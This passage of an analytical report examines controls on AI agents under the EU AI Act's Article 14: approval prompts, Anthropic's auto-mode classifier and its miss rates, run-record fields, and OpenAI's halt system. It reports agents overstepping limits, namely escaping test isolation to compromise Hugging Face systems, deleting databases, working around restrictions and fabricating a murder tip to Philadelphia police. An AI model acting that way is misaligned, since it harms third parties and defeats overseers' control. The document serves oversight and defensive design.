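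An agent that can run its own code is harder to control, because the engine may treat a whole script as one step. The company therefore needs a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach. The paper also assumes that current agents do not plan around the rules. It called this assumption reasonable in March 2026, but an incident in July 2026 undermined it. As Kainan and Hershman recount, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages that the test did not allow.

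The paper's three authors are all affiliated with Kyvvu, the company that develops the example engine, and the paper reports no experiments. The case for rules that take history into account is still strong, because a check that ignores earlier steps cannot enforce a rule about them. It is unknown how many violations such an engine would prevent in a real company.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

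Until recently, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

As with a low override rate among benefits officials, this may only mean the commands were safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are willing to say no. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another design, which reveals little about whether they would notice a dangerous command.

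An experiment with planted errors gives a clearer answer. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could actually run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier that decides whether to block an action. It published the totals and the cases where the two disagreed, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

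| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so having a person read every prompt adds almost nothing to the classifier. The testers also became less attentive, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

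The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts. But the gap is very large, and the pattern matches the research on automation bias. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had also at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

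Kaptein and colleagues call a pause for human approval "a direct implementation" of Article 14. Given these results, that is hard to accept when the agent prompts for approval at every step. They also warn that sending every action to a reviewer would comply with the article's wording but defeat its purpose.

### Classifiers that decide what a person sees

A sandbox removes the need for many prompts because a mistake inside it can't damage anything outside, but someone has to configure it for each new tool, and an agent that needs the internet or the company's servers has to leave it. Since August 2026, Claude Code has instead used the classifier by default for most subscribers, in a setting called auto mode. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For most other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons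 more carefully about whatever it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the second stage cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised false negatives from 6.6% to 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code has not agreed to let it erase the code's history.

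The miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

The last figure comes from an outside stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Some of the risky changes in that test never reached the classifier because they were file edits of a kind that auto mode allows without a check. The testers deliberately chose unclear cases, so the 81% is no more typical of daily work than the 5.7%. A provider who quoted only one of these numbers to an authority would give a misleading account of the guardrail.

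Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. The classifier, which misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, would stop about eight of the ten and block about 40 harmless actions. A person with the testers' 13.6% catch rate would read all 10,000 prompts and stop one or two dangerous actions. Someone reviewing only the 48 blocked actions might read them more carefully, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this. In auto mode, a blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

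Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. An outside firm tested attacks that used hidden malicious instructions. None succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves.

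Legally, the classifier is a guardrail and cannot replace the "natural persons" in Article 14. The provider of a hiring agent could use a classifier for routine steps and add a fixed rule that sends every rejection to a person. Claude Code has such rules. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an action that matches an "ask" rule stops even an unattended run until someone opens the session and answers the prompt. If the agent proposes a rejection at 2 a.m., the applicant waits until morning, which does little harm. An agent that handles urgent medical messages would need someone on call. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

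### What a run record must hold

A "commit" is a saved set of changes to a project's code, stored with an author and a time. An agent's commit looks much the same as a programmer's, and it shows what changed but not which model did the work, which tools it called, or whether anyone reviewed the result. The program that runs the agent usually keeps a transcript, but Kainan and Hershman note that the transcript is "only a pile of logs" if it doesn't record which commit it led to.

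Their proposal has two parts. A session log records one run of the agent. A signed statement then names the outcome, such as a commit or a closed support case, and lists the sessions that produced it, with a hash of each log. Some of the fields are mandatory and others are not:

| Field | Mandatory? | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Program that ran the agent, and its version | Yes | Whether a known fault affected the run |
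| Model actually used | No | Whether the company had approved that model |
| Time and type of each event | Yes | The order of events |
| Details of each tool call | No | What the agent sent, and to whom |
| Policies given to the agent | No | Which written rules the agent received |
| Accountable owner | Yes | Who answers for the result |
| Reviewer | Only where a person works alongside the agent | Whether anyone checked the result |

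A log that meets only the minimum has too little detail for an investigation. It could record that the agent called a tool at 10:02, but not which tool or what the agent sent. The provider of a hiring agent should make all seven fields mandatory. It should also log each decision of the policy engine with the version of the rules, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

Existing formats each leave out part of this. A software bill of materials lists the components in a product but not the session that added them. A draft format called TRACE records the model, the policy and a hash of the tool calls, but does not link them to the resulting commit. A voluntary standard from the security organisation OWASP comes closer on oversight, since it specifies recording the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision.

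Even a full record can leave a legal question open. In Janssen's example of borrowed authority, a manager lets an agent send offers to applicants until Friday but withdraws the permission on Thursday at noon, and the agent sends an offer at 12:05. A log that contains only "offer sent, permission used" does not show that the permission had ended. The log also has to include who gave the permission, what it covered, and when it began and ended.

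Like a hash chain, the signature makes later edits to the record detectable but does not prove that the record is complete or true. Kainan and Hershman therefore keep the logs and the signing key where the agent's tools can't reach them, and use a gate to block any change without a record. Both work for JFrog, which makes software for storing and releasing code. They describe a design but report no results from its use. Even with these safeguards, the reviewer field can name someone who only clicked "approve".

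The record will also contain the personal data that the guardrails protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the decisions and scores where auditors can easily read them, and storing the contents of each step separately, under stricter access controls, for use only when someone investigates an incident.

### A deleted database and a false police tip

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's production database, and no control blocked the command. A policy engine can easily recognise a request to delete a database and require a person's approval for it, without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions.

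Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar mishaps with its own agents. One agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change a production database. The agents were trying to help but went further than the user intended. The classifier has since worked at least some of the time inside the company. It flagged commands before they could run and shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips, and it stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload had failed.

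Other controls worked much less well in the cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms and worked around restrictions, in some cases on US government agencies' websites. Anthropic says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

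The best-documented case began on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives enough detail to go through the controls:

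| Control | State |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | Present, but incomplete: they ruled out logins, purchases and personal data, but not forms |
| Enforced block on submitting forms | Absent or ineffective |
| Approval by a person | Absent: the test ran automatically |
| Record of the run | Present, since Anthropic could later quote the message, but apparently unread for about two months |
| Spam check at the police department | Effective: nobody passed the tip on for investigation |

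The instructions were a list of forbidden actions, and such a list fails whenever its author forgets one. A safer rule for random websites would let the agent read pages and block any other action unless someone had approved it. This would also block harmless forms, such as a search box, but that is acceptable in a test.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The record may have been adequate, but, like Knight Capital's warning emails, it was no use while nobody read it. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them. After Anthropic briefed the White House, officials said that AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents, which companies can do only if they look for the incidents.

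Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This form of access control does not require judging individual actions. It should prevent further false tips from these tests, but the tests can no longer show how the models behave on real websites.

### How quickly a halt takes effect

Some problems will get past the rules and the classifiers, so an operator also needs a way to stop running agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job that runs a model on the company's research infrastructure. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room goes down. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the measures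 around it, including sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

The 35 seconds start with the decision, so the total delay depends mostly on what happens before it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the arrangement in August 2026, when OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up and expected staff to pause the activity if a serious violation was likely. Suppose that target still applies, that staff need five minutes to decide, and that an agent makes one tool call every five seconds:

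| Stage | Time | Tool calls in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| From concern to alert | Up to 30 minutes | 360 |
| From alert to decision | 5 minutes | 60 |
| From decision to halt | 35 seconds | 7 |

Halving the time the halt takes would prevent three or four calls, while halving the time the alert takes would prevent 180. The halt is therefore effective, but it can't make up for slow detection.

A guardrail that acts without waiting for a person to decide avoids this delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its tests that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Its scope is narrow. It would probably not have flagged the police tip, because the agent in that test was meant to have internet access.

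Stopping a model's output also does not undo what the agent has already done, just as a kill switch in trading does not reverse completed trades. Emails stay sent, and a program that the agent started earlier may keep running on another machine. The halt can itself cause harm. If an agent stops halfway through a payroll run, half the staff go unpaid, and a second agent that restarts the run may pay some people twice. To meet Article 14's requirement of a safe state, an engineer should test the halt at points in a task where stopping could cause problems, and check how long it takes and what state it leaves the work in.
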